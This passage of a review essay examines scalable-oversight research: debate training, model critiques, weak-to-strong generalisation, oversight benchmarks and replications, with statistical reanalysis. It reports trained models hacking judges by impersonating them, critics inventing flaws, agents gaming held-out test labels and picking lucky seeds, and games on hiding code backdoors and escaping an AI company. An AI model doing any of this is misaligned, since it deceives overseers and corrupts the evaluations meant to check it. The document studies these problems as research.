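Suppose, as an invented example, that each debate run has ten independent measurements along its plateau and each baseline run has three near its peak. With the sample sizes above, choosing the best measurement would inflate debate's peak by about 1.6 points and the baseline's by 0.7, so debate's true lead would be 1.1 points instead of 2.1. If the run on true answers also had a plateau of ten measurements, the share of the gap recovered would fall from 45% to about 27%. The actual bias could be smaller or larger,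 depending on how many stages were close to the peak. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the stage on half of the validation problems and measuring accuracy on the other half.

### What the full training curves add

Peak accuracy is less useful than the full accuracy curves, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may train well past that point. The curves show what happens to accuracy after the peak, and they are stronger evidence for debate than the two-point difference in peaks.

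In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers fell steadily. With a critic, the correlation took much longer to decline, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the higher peak.

The transcripts show that the baseline model fooled the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The debate-trained model still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same tricks.

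A curve with hundreds of steps is still one run, so the minimum p-value of 0.057 also applies to a comparison of how far accuracy fell. But Kenton and colleagues report that training on the judge's verdicts without a critic led to judge hacking in every setup they tried, including ones with a weaker judge, a fifth of the training data, or prompts that told the model to give wrong answers. Debate again preserved the judge's accuracy better in the version with wrong-answer prompts and the standard judge. If that version had one run per method, and every debate run preserved accuracy better than every baseline run, the nine runs together would give a p-value of 2/126, or 0.016.

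The main alternative explanation is that debate trained the model more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of the baseline's to keep debate stable. Only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions, and the rest trained the critic. At any given step, the debate model had therefore undergone much less training against the judge than the baseline had, which could delay judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing.

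Debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then stayed steady, which is some evidence against mere delay. When the researchers matched solutions and critiques from nearby checkpoints, neither side improved consistently after that point. A baseline run with the lower learning rate, trained for proportionally longer, would test this more directly.

The same concern affects an experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to write fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic helped this judge, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped it further. With the reply, the trained model nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the standard judge and a critic but no reply. But each added turn also reduced the share of training devoted to solutions, to about a third with three turns.

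### When the critic hacks the judge

Which of the two methods ranks higher depends on the length limit for the critic's arguments. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. A comparison based on those runs would have favoured the baseline. The researchers now think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players.

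The length limits reduced the problem, but the critic still used capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic flaws. One prompt had told it to confirm correct solutions, but training for the reward overrode that instruction. A short limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The four debate runs are therefore evidence about debate with short critiques, which the researchers adopted after other versions failed. The researchers also tried to improve the baseline by showing the judge pairs of solutions and by requiring numbered steps, but both changes made it worse.

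Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems. There too, debate made the model's solutions more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than training without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution emphatically. In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

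Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question without training any weights. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every combination. They then calculated which solutions would win if each player picked its best attempts. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but letting the critic pick its most damaging attack made almost no further difference.

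| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main results |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the arguing model itself | Qwen3.6-35B in the main results |
| Tasks | Contest mathematics with room to improve | Easier mathematics, largely solved at the start | 28 coding, proof and puzzle questions the model usually failed |
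| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection from stored attempts |
| Runs per method | 3 without a critic, 4 with one | 1 | None |

The two training experiments agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, solutions were better with a critic, and an unrestrained critic overwhelmed the judge. The difference in critique length could explain much of the remaining disagreement, since 768 tokens is several hundred words. The critic spoke last in the Qwen experiment and in the main Gemini runs, but not in the Gemini version with a reply.

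Task difficulty and the choice of models may matter too. Qwen could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues suspect this is why the other team restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. On easy problems, most solutions are correct, so a critic rewarded for winning has few real errors to find and more incentive to invent them. The Llama judge may also have been easier to intimidate. When the arguing model also served as the judge, the methods produced similar accuracy and judge hacking developed more slowly.

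All of these conditions changed at once, so the experiments can't show which one mattered. The Qwen experiment also used a single seed for each method. A useful next experiment would vary the length limit on one set of problems, with the same models and several seeds for each limit.

### Does the critic need training?

Experiments also disagree on whether the critic must learn alongside the solver. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and concluded that training the critic was essential. *RLAC* (Wu, 2026) also found that critics trained alongside the solver worked better than fixed ones for factual text and code generation. But the results from Arcadia Alignment seem to suggest that a prompted critic is enough.

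That null result is weaker than it looks. The procedure, called best-of-*n*, draws *n* attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. If a pool contains *N* attempts, the chance of selecting the one ranked *k* from the bottom is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 attempts and *n* = 10, the best attempt wins 18% of the time and one of the top five wins 65% of the time. On coding questions without a critic, this pressure was enough to produce judge hacking, in which the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. Adding a critic removed the effect. But the selection works separately on each question, so the solver can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. Training lets it do this, and could also teach it the blind spots of a fixed critic.

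The "unoptimised" critic was also stronger than a typical frozen critic, because the researchers scored each solution against it by averaging the judge's scores over all 50 critiques, which reduces the effect of weak critiques and judge errors. In a follow-up comment on the post that separated the two effects, averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest ones added little except on coding questions with rebuttals. A frozen critic that writes one critique during training would not benefit from averaging.

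The small number of questions also limits what the experiment could detect. If the benefit of optimising the critic varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the minimum detectable effect is about 8 points with 28 questions and about 13 with the 10 coding questions alone. Debate's lead over the baseline in the Gemini experiment was 2 points. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 440 questions, which would cost about $220,000 at the reported $500 or so per question. Most of that cost is for rebuttals, and a version without them would need only a twentieth as many model calls.

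Arcadia Alignment reported this uncertainty better than most groups. For the coding questions with rebuttals, its bootstrap resampled questions, then solutions, then critiques, and kept the comparison between the two critics paired. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether optimising the critic was useful, unnecessary or harmful. They also got similar results with other judges and debaters, and with 30 questions chosen at random from those the model got right only some of the time. These similar results make a large average benefit from best-of-ten selection less likely, but a small benefit, or one that emerges only over a long training run, remains possible.

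## Critiques, weak-to-strong training and benchmarks of several protocols

Debate is one of several ways to help a weak supervisor. Some researchers show people a model's critique of an answer, without a debate. Others train a strong model on a weak model's labels and hope it will outperform the weak model. Two groups have also tried to measure several protocols on a common scale. As before, calculations without a named source use the published figures and assume independent observations.

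### Critiques and the flaws people find

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries. People read a summary of one aspect of a text and wrote down every flaw they could find. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from a person, or from a person who had planted a hard-to-spot flaw. With and without assistance, this made six conditions, and for each question a different person worked in each condition.

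With suggested critiques, people found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. But the number of flaws found depends partly on how many critiques people receive. In an earlier trial, participants found 0.74 flaws per answer with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and they may have accepted some critiques that were wrong.

The planted flaws are a better test, because the person who planted a flaw knows what it is. People found 45% of planted flaws with help and 27% without. The published error bars of ±5 points show one standard error, so the 95% interval for the 18-point difference runs from about 4 to 32 points. The same questions appeared in both conditions, so a paired analysis might narrow this interval.

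The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the other critiques were valid. With assistance, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per answer. The valid share hardly changed (73% without assistance and 71% with it), so invalid critiques must have risen too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per answer. Saunders and colleagues also report that assisted people found more critiques that were both valid and new (0.24 per answer against 0.18), but the interval for that difference, −0.09 to 0.21, includes zero, so the data don't support the claim.

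Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques of computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, on people's ratings of critiques. Contractors had inserted bugs into most of the programs used in training. For the evaluation, contractors compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written each one.

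On programs with inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time. The published interval for that figure, 60.5% to 65.1%, is a 69% interval, or about one standard error on either side. The 95% interval is about 58% to 67%, still clearly above 50%. People had already caught the natural bugs, which may have made the human critics look better.

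These preferences are a noisy measure of quality. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a specified bug. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also invented more. The ranking of two critics can therefore depend on how long the experimenters let the critiques be and how heavily they count false alarms.

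McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave ratings that low to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison mixes two effects, because CriticGPT selected the answers and its critiques influenced the reviewers. Showing contractors the flagged answers without the critiques would separate the two.

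### Critiques and the verdicts people reach

A person who finds more flaws won't necessarily reach better verdicts. Both teams tested verdicts directly and reported the disappointing results in appendices.

Saunders and colleagues first asked people to choose the better of two answers, and used the pooled judgments of five unassisted people as the answer key. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, while the model's critiques brought small improvements that were within the noise. They dropped this task because it needed much more labelling to show an effect, and moved to counting flaws, where they expected an effect to be easiest to measure.

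McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick which of two programs for a hard contest problem passed the tests, without running the code. Critiques made a small, statistically insignificant difference, and the researchers called the results "broadly negative". They suspect this is because they put more effort into getting solutions than critiques. They had sampled the model many times to solve problems this hard, but sampled only one critique of each solution, from an early critic.

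Neither result rules out a useful benefit. A later test with model judges, by Elasky and colleagues, was more favourable on some pairings, where a single critique raised the judge's score about as much as a full debate did. On other pairings, the critique made almost no difference. The claim that critiques help people find flaws has held up in two settings, summaries and code, but there is much weaker support for the claim that they help people choose the right answer.

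### How much of the gap does a student recover?

A critique improves the supervisor's judgment. Weak-to-strong training leaves the judgment as it is and relies on the stronger model to learn the task in spite of its supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment, which has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance, *W*.
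2. Train a large model on those imperfect labels. Its accuracy is the student's performance, *S*.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, *C*.

The performance gap recovered is

*R* = (*S* − *W*)/(*C* − *W*).

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 84%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied the weak model exactly, mistakes included, would recover none of it. The 45% that Kenton and colleagues reported for debate training is the same kind of ratio with different endpoints.

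The ratio makes tasks of different difficulty comparable, but it also magnifies errors. Suppose all three accuracies have the same standard error *s*, their errors are independent, and the gap is *g*. The standard error of *R* is then roughly

*s* × √(1 + *R*² + (1 − *R*)²)/*g*.

If each model's score has a standard error of 1 point and the student closes half of a 20-point gap, the 95% interval for the share recovered runs from 38% to 62%. With a 5-point gap, it runs from 2% to 98%. With a 2-point gap, the formula becomes unreliable because sampling error could easily make the measured gap zero or negative. Testing all three models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty because some of the errors cancel.

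In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% on 500 mathematics problems and the ceiling model scored 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 points. On 5,000 problems the same models scored 9.34% and 20.12%, a gap of 10.8 points. A student scoring 15% on both sets would have recovered 44% of the gap on the small set and 53% on the large one. If the errors are independent, the confidence interval for the gap on 500 problems runs from about 4 to 13 points. That is too wide to rank two training methods that recover similar shares, although the paper concludes that the small set is reliable enough.

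### Large differences between tasks

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on 22 language-classification tasks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer.

| Task | Ordinary training on weak labels | Larger students | What helped |
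|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Over 20% recovered even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovered more | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in model size | Recovered less | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No clear gain | Extra training on the replies without the preferences |

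The confidence loss rewards the student for making confident predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt the performance of smaller students. Another method uses intermediate models, so that a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a still larger one. This improved results on chess, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. The researchers state that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings.

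Taking the median across tasks was sensible, because one task with a tiny gap can produce an extreme ratio and distort the mean. The researchers checked results against the correct labels many times while developing their methods, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. The 80% figure is therefore less likely to be a product of tuning.

The rule for stopping training also affects the result, because a student trained for too long starts to learn its supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked raised the share of the performance gap recovered by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with stopping according to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues describe using correct labels this way as cheating, since a real supervisor would not have them, and did not do so for their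 main language results. A paper that did could report a 10-point improvement without having improved the training method.

A positive score also doesn't show that the weak labels helped. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same large model did with no puzzle training. The ratio can't show this because it compares the student with its supervisor. A fourth score, for the large model before puzzle training, would show whether the student had improved.

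### Repetitions on open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as supervisor and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 as student. It tested them on 25 datasets, made up of the original 22 language tasks and a few additions. On four datasets, every model was nearly perfect, which left no gap between supervisor and student to measure. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21.

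This is good evidence for the basic effect. If student and supervisor were equally good, 21 wins out of 21 would happen less than once in a million times. The datasets aren't fully independent, since one appears in two versions, but no plausible correlation would explain winning every time. The repetition used new models and developers with mostly the same datasets, so it extends the finding to other models but hardly at all to other kinds of task.

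The proposed improvement, a confidence loss, did less well. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a one-sided t-test gave a p-value of 0.135, and a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave 0.079. A sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.03. The tests can disagree this way if most gains were small and a few losses were large. EleutherAI concludes that the evidence for a benefit is weak, which is a fair reading.

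This doesn't contradict the jump from 25% to 80% either, because that result came from a far larger difference between supervisor and student. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues had also found little effect at model sizes like these. Testing the claim properly would require repeating the experiment with a much larger student.

EleutherAI also tried several ideas of its own, none of which consistently beat ordinary training. In one, the student relabelled its training data and a fresh copy of the student learned from the new labels. Others used different loss functions, or simple classifiers that used the large model's internal activity to predict, replace or filter the weak labels.

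*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reported similarly poor results for earlier methods, then a much higher score. The study used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a four-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on data about which chat replies people preferred. The best method recovered 23% of the gap, in line with the 2023 results on reward modelling. The two findings are not fully independent, because Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike worked on both papers.

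The team then set nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem. After 800 combined hours, the agents' best method recovered 97%. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring against the test labels as often as they liked, so the test set was no longer fully held out. If the measured share had a standard error of 5 percentage points and the agents submitted 500 equally good methods, the best-scoring one would look about 15 points better than it was. A chance gain of that size can't explain a rise from 23% to 97%, but it could easily change the order of the best methods. Wen and colleagues also report that agents repeatedly picked out lucky random seeds, and that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

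The tests on other data are more informative. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods, which had recovered 78% on the small models, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the large model's own preferences poorly, which may be right, but no later run has confirmed it. The basic weak-to-strong effect has now appeared in several families of models, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the task and the models.

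### A score for how much honesty pays

Judge accuracy is hard to compare across protocols because it depends on how often the arguing model is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid this problem, which their OpenTrust example illustrates. They run each protocol twice on every question. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer probability *p*. In the other it argues for the false answer, to which the judge gives probability *q*. The agent score difference is

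log *p* − log *q*.

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. A high difference means a model trained to persuade this judge would do better by telling the truth.

For the published results, the researchers replaced logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors and stay finite when the judge is certain. They tested 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The arguing models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The slopes in the table measure how the score difference changes as the arguing model gets better at persuading the judge.

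| Protocol | Versions | Agent score difference | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Judge alone | 1 | 1.24 | None |
| One argument, no questions | 1 | 1.23 | 12.1 |
| Consultancy with questions | 4 | 0.28 to 0.37 | −7.2 to 6.8 |

The Brier formula printed in the paper simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*), which is the judge's average probability for the right answer under random assignment, rescaled to run from −2 to 2. On that reading, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 85% in debate, 81% when judging alone and 57% to 59% in consultancy. The new score therefore ranks the protocols in the same order as assigned consultancy would, though the logarithmic version would not always do so.

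Debate's lead over consultancy is at least 1.0 on this scale. The researchers give no confidence intervals, but even if the difference had a standard deviation of 2 across questions, its standard error with 100 questions would be only 0.2, so the lead is reliable for these questions and this judge. Debate's lead over the unaided judge is about 4 percentage points of probability, which could well be chance with 100 questions.

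The reason for consultancy's low score is less certain. Judges who read a single argument did about as well as judges with no help, and scores fell sharply only when the judge could ask questions. The researchers attribute the drop to the interaction, which they think lets a consultant manipulate the judge. But the debate and single-argument protocols shared one prompt, while consultants had another that told them to answer "with the sole goal of convincing" the judge. Running the single-argument protocol with the consultants' prompt would show how much the wording contributed.

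The evidence about trends is far weaker. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that more persuasive models make truth-telling more attractive in debate but not in consultancy. Each slope is estimated from five arguing models, but two of these are Claude models already in the set with a calculator added, so only three are distinct. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant. The four versions of consultancy differ only in who speaks first and in the number of turns, yet their slopes are −7.2, −1.7, 1.9 and 6.8, which average about zero with a standard deviation of 5.9. Debate's slopes average 1.3, so the results give no reason to think the true trends differ.

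Slopes this erratic are to be expected if the arguing models hardly differ in persuasiveness, and the researchers note that consultants were consistently persuasive. When the points lie close together on the horizontal axis, a small change in one of them can change the fitted line's slope from steeply negative to steeply positive.

Debate's positive slope may also result partly from how the two quantities in it are defined. When a debater faces a copy of itself and both speak at the same time, the two runs are the same debate, so the judge's probability for the true answer determines both quantities. If that probability rises from 70% to 85% on a single question, the agent score difference rises from 0.8 to 1.4 and the measure of persuasiveness rises from −0.43 to −0.32. Anything that makes a usually correct judge more confident will therefore produce an upward trend.

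### Skill ratings in four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared a wider range of tasks by treating each as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat oversight. They had every overseer play every opponent and converted the results to Elo ratings, the chess scale Khan and colleagues had used for debaters. They gave each model one rating as overseer and another as opponent.

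They then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They fitted each plot with a line that could level off where a model was too weak to play or too strong to improve. In debate and in a role-played escape from an AI company, overseers improved with general ability while opponents stayed about level. In Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer, both improved, but overseers did so faster. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, opponents improved faster.

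Each fitted line has only one point per model, however many games the models play. With ten models, for example, a correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant, and models from the same developer are not independent samples. In the escape game, each pair of models played 50 times, so a win rate near 50% has an interval of ±14 percentage points even before a line is fitted. The results also depend on the choice of questions. In debate, the overseer's rating rose with general ability on three datasets but stayed mostly flat on a fourth, which consisted of yes-or-no questions.

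The headline figures extrapolate from these lines. Engels and colleagues imagine a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and they multiply the chances of success at each step. For a final opponent 400 general rating points above the first overseer, the best chain succeeds this often:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
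| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice the hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

These percentages do not rank the four games as methods of oversight, because random play succeeds more often in some games than in others. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, so debate's 51.7% is less than 2 points better than guessing. Their claim that random players almost never win the other games seems wrong for Mafia. With five villagers and one killer, if each vote removed a random player, the villagers would win 38% of games that open with a day and 47% of games that open with a night. Even a chain of two such games would succeed 14% or 22% of the time, so villagers may need no skill to reach the 13.5% estimated for Mafia.

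In the code game, an overseer's rating depends partly on how often its opponents fail to write a working backdoor. An opponent scores only if its altered program still passes the original tests, gives the wrong output on a chosen input and goes unnoticed. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models won more often because more of their programs worked. Among working programs, those from stronger models were no more likely to go unnoticed. The estimated success rate would therefore change if every opponent started with a working backdoor.

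## Deliberate repetitions and the rankings that have held up

When two oversight experiments disagree, they usually differ in tasks, models and prompts, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. A deliberate repetition changes as little as possible. Very few people have attempted one, and two of the first three attempts described below were projects for the same introductory course on AI alignment. As before, calculations without a named source use the published figures and assume that questions are independent.

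### The hidden-story experiment for $60

Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues with the original code. John Hughes, one of the original authors, answered technical questions. GPT-4 Turbo played every role, and each protocol ran on 40 questions. The experiment took about four hours and cost about $60. The main difference from the original was that Fleming used each debater's first attempt at a speech, whereas the original team had picked the most persuasive of 16 attempts.

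| Protocol | Right verdicts out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 16 | 40% |
| Consultant with the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
| Consultant with the right answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 | 75% |
| Judge reads the story | 34 | 85% |

Debate's lead over no help is 42.5 points, with an interval of 23 to 62. Fleming had predicted at least 20.

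For consultancy, Fleming reports an average of 57.5%, or 46 right verdicts out of 80, but the two consultancy rows add up to 52, or 65%. (Adding the debate row's 33 to 13 by mistake would give 46.) With the corrected figure, debate leads assigned consultancy by 17.5 points instead of 25, with an interval of about 3 to 32. The minimum detectable effect for this comparison is about 20 points, so 40 questions were enough to detect a lead like the original 22 points, but not a lead half that size.

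The two experiments are similar enough to combine. Weighting each lead by the inverse of its squared standard error gives an average of 19 points, with an interval of 8 to 30. The interval should be wider if some questions appeared in both experiments.

Fleming also found that accuracy was 7.5 points lower when the judge could ask questions, and suggested that questions help only when the debaters are more persuasive. The interval for that difference is −25 to 10 points, which is too wide to support any explanation.

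### A hundred school mathematics problems

Researchers in two mentoring programmes, MATS and SPAR, repeated one of the nine tasks from the 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, using grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They generated a wrong answer with a false proof for each of 100 problems, then tested four judges and seven debaters. They used mostly different models from the original experiment and one round of debate instead of three.

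As in the original study, debate did slightly better than consultancy, did not consistently beat an unaided judge, and did not work better with more persuasive debaters. The researchers concluded that they had basically replicated the earlier findings.

But two of those three findings are null results, and a small experiment will usually reproduce a null result whether or not there is a real effect. With the variance from the earlier worked example, 100 problems give a minimum detectable effect of 14 points. The one significant gain over an unaided judge in the original closed tasks was about 4 points, which this experiment would have detected about one time in eight. Using seven debaters averages out some of the randomness in the speeches, but not the randomness from the choice of problems.

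The test of persuasiveness was also weak because it had only seven debaters, so a correlation had to exceed 0.75 to be significant. The ratings look odd too, since GPT-4o came last with both Llama judges while the older GPT-3.5 came first with both GPT judges. They may reflect a judge's taste, or a model's willingness to defend a false proof, more than ability. The lack of a trend is therefore poor evidence about what happens as debaters become more capable.

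### A debate experiment without a baseline

In *Arguing for the Truth?*, Mester had Claude 3.5 Sonnet debate Gemini 1.5 Pro, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. The models debated 25 yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles and 25 from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. They debated each question twice, swapping sides. Mester borrowed parts of the protocol from earlier experiments but reported no results for consultancy or for an unaided judge, so the results can't confirm or contradict any ranking.

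Scoring choices can matter a lot in a small experiment. In six of the 50 debates on Wikipedia questions, the judge chose "True" as the right answer but named the debater arguing for "False" as the winner. Mester scored these debates by the named winner. Scoring them by the chosen answer could have changed accuracy by up to 12 points.

Mester also compared how often each model won when assigned the right answer and when assigned the wrong one. The gap was 19 points for Gemini on MMLU and 0.3 points for Claude on the Wikipedia questions. With 25 debates on each side, each gap is uncertain by roughly ±28 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. In several mathematics and physics debates, models gave up their assigned answers, as had happened in the early trials by Khan and colleagues.

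### Repetitions that stayed out of the papers

Some repetitions are known only from comments or later reanalysis. Dan Valentine, a co-author of Khan and colleagues' paper, wrote in a forum discussion that the team had given a GPT-4 judge the human transcripts from Michael and colleagues' experiment. The model was more accurate after debates than after consultancies and agreed with the human judges much more often in debates. Valentine gave no figures. Because the check changed only the judge, it is evidence that the ranking did not depend on those 19 people, but it included no new debates.

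Valentine was also more cautious about weaker judges than the paper's averages might suggest. He said debate's advantage was large with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, slight with Claude 2.1 and unclear with GPT-3.5. He did not consider the team's failures on tasks with nothing hidden strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on those tasks.

Bowman and colleagues repeated their sandwiching experiment and gave the new data to Recchia and colleagues. On factual questions, longer conversations were again linked to wrong answers. People sent an average of 5.8 messages before a wrong answer and 3.6 before a right one, about twice the original gap. On reading questions, neither dataset had such a link. The idea that people answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the model has therefore held up only for factual questions.

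Nobody appears to have closely repeated the hidden-story experiments with human judges, probably in part because they take so much time. A member of the New York University team estimated that one debate between people takes about two person-hours, so repeating the team's 154 debates would take about 300 person-hours, not counting consultancies.

### How independent are the repetitions?

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme run by the NeurIPS conference, sorts repetitions by whether the data and the analytical tools are new. Replicable results hold with new data and the same tools, robust results hold with the same data and new tools, and generalisable results hold when both are new. A repeated oversight experiment can also share authors and models with the original, so the table below grades repetitions on four features.

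| Repetition | Authors | Code or prompts | Questions | Models | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming, after Khan and colleagues | New, with help from an original author | Original code | Same test | Same | Low |
| Khan and colleagues, after Michael and colleagues | One shared | New prompts for AI debaters | Same test | AI instead of human debaters | Low to medium |
| Kenton and colleagues in 2024, after Khan and colleagues | New | Adapted prompts | Same test and two others | Mostly new | Medium |
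| The GSM8K repetition, after Kenton and colleagues | New | Own code | Same test, new wrong answers | Mostly new | Medium |
| EleutherAI, after Burns and colleagues | New | Same procedure | Mostly the same datasets | New | Medium |
| Elasky and colleagues, after Kenton and colleagues | New | Extended a third team's code | New | New | High |
| Carro and colleagues, after the earlier human experiments | New | New | New | New | High |

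The shared author in the second row is Samuel Bowman, who worked on all four experiments with human judges on QuALITY. His involvement did not make the results agree, since two were null and two were positive. But people who work together tend to share views about which tasks and formats are worth testing, and they don't test those views when they repeat their own experiments.

Shared code carries a different risk, because a fault in it can produce the same false result twice. Elasky and colleagues built their experiment on software that Samuel Arnesen wrote for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They changed it substantially, and their tasks are unrelated to QuALITY, so a shared fault is less of a concern than in Fleming's repetition.

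When a repetition is more independent of the original experiment, a disagreement between their results is also harder to interpret. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, and in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?* they accepted a reader's point that this is not adversarial debate. A failure in their experiment would therefore not have refuted a claim about debaters who must defend opposite answers.

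### Seven claims

In the table below, "repeated" means that a team with different authors and models found a result in the same direction, and no comparable experiment clearly found the opposite. "Conditional" means that results differ and some feature of the experiments plausibly explains why. "Contradicted" means that results differ without such an explanation, and "untested" would mean that nobody has made the comparison. The third column includes null results, many of which are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit.

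| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against, or no effect found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate beats assigned consultancy when the text is hidden | Michael and colleagues with human debaters; Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues in 2024; Fleming | Michael and colleagues with GPT-4 debaters | Repeated |
| Debate beats an unaided judge who can see everything | Elasky and colleagues on three pairings; Kenton and colleagues in 2024 with one judge; Carro and colleagues with people | Early trials by Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues in 2024 with three judges; the GSM8K repetition; Elasky and colleagues on two pairings | Conditional |
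| Stronger debaters make judges more accurate | Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues in 2024 on hidden texts; the 2024 self-play experiment | Radhakrishnan at Anthropic; Kenton and colleagues in 2024 on closed tasks; the GSM8K repetition | Conditional |
| Rebuttals help | Arcadia Alignment on code and grid puzzles; Kenton and colleagues in 2026 with a weakened judge | Parrish and colleagues; Elasky and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues in 2026 with the standard judge; Arcadia Alignment on formal proofs | Conditional |
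| Debate training resists judge hacking | Kenton and colleagues in 2026 with short critiques | The same team without a length limit; the Qwen training experiment | Conditional |
| Results with model judges predict results with human judges | Khan and colleagues; the unpublished check that Valentine described | Carro and colleagues | Contradicted |
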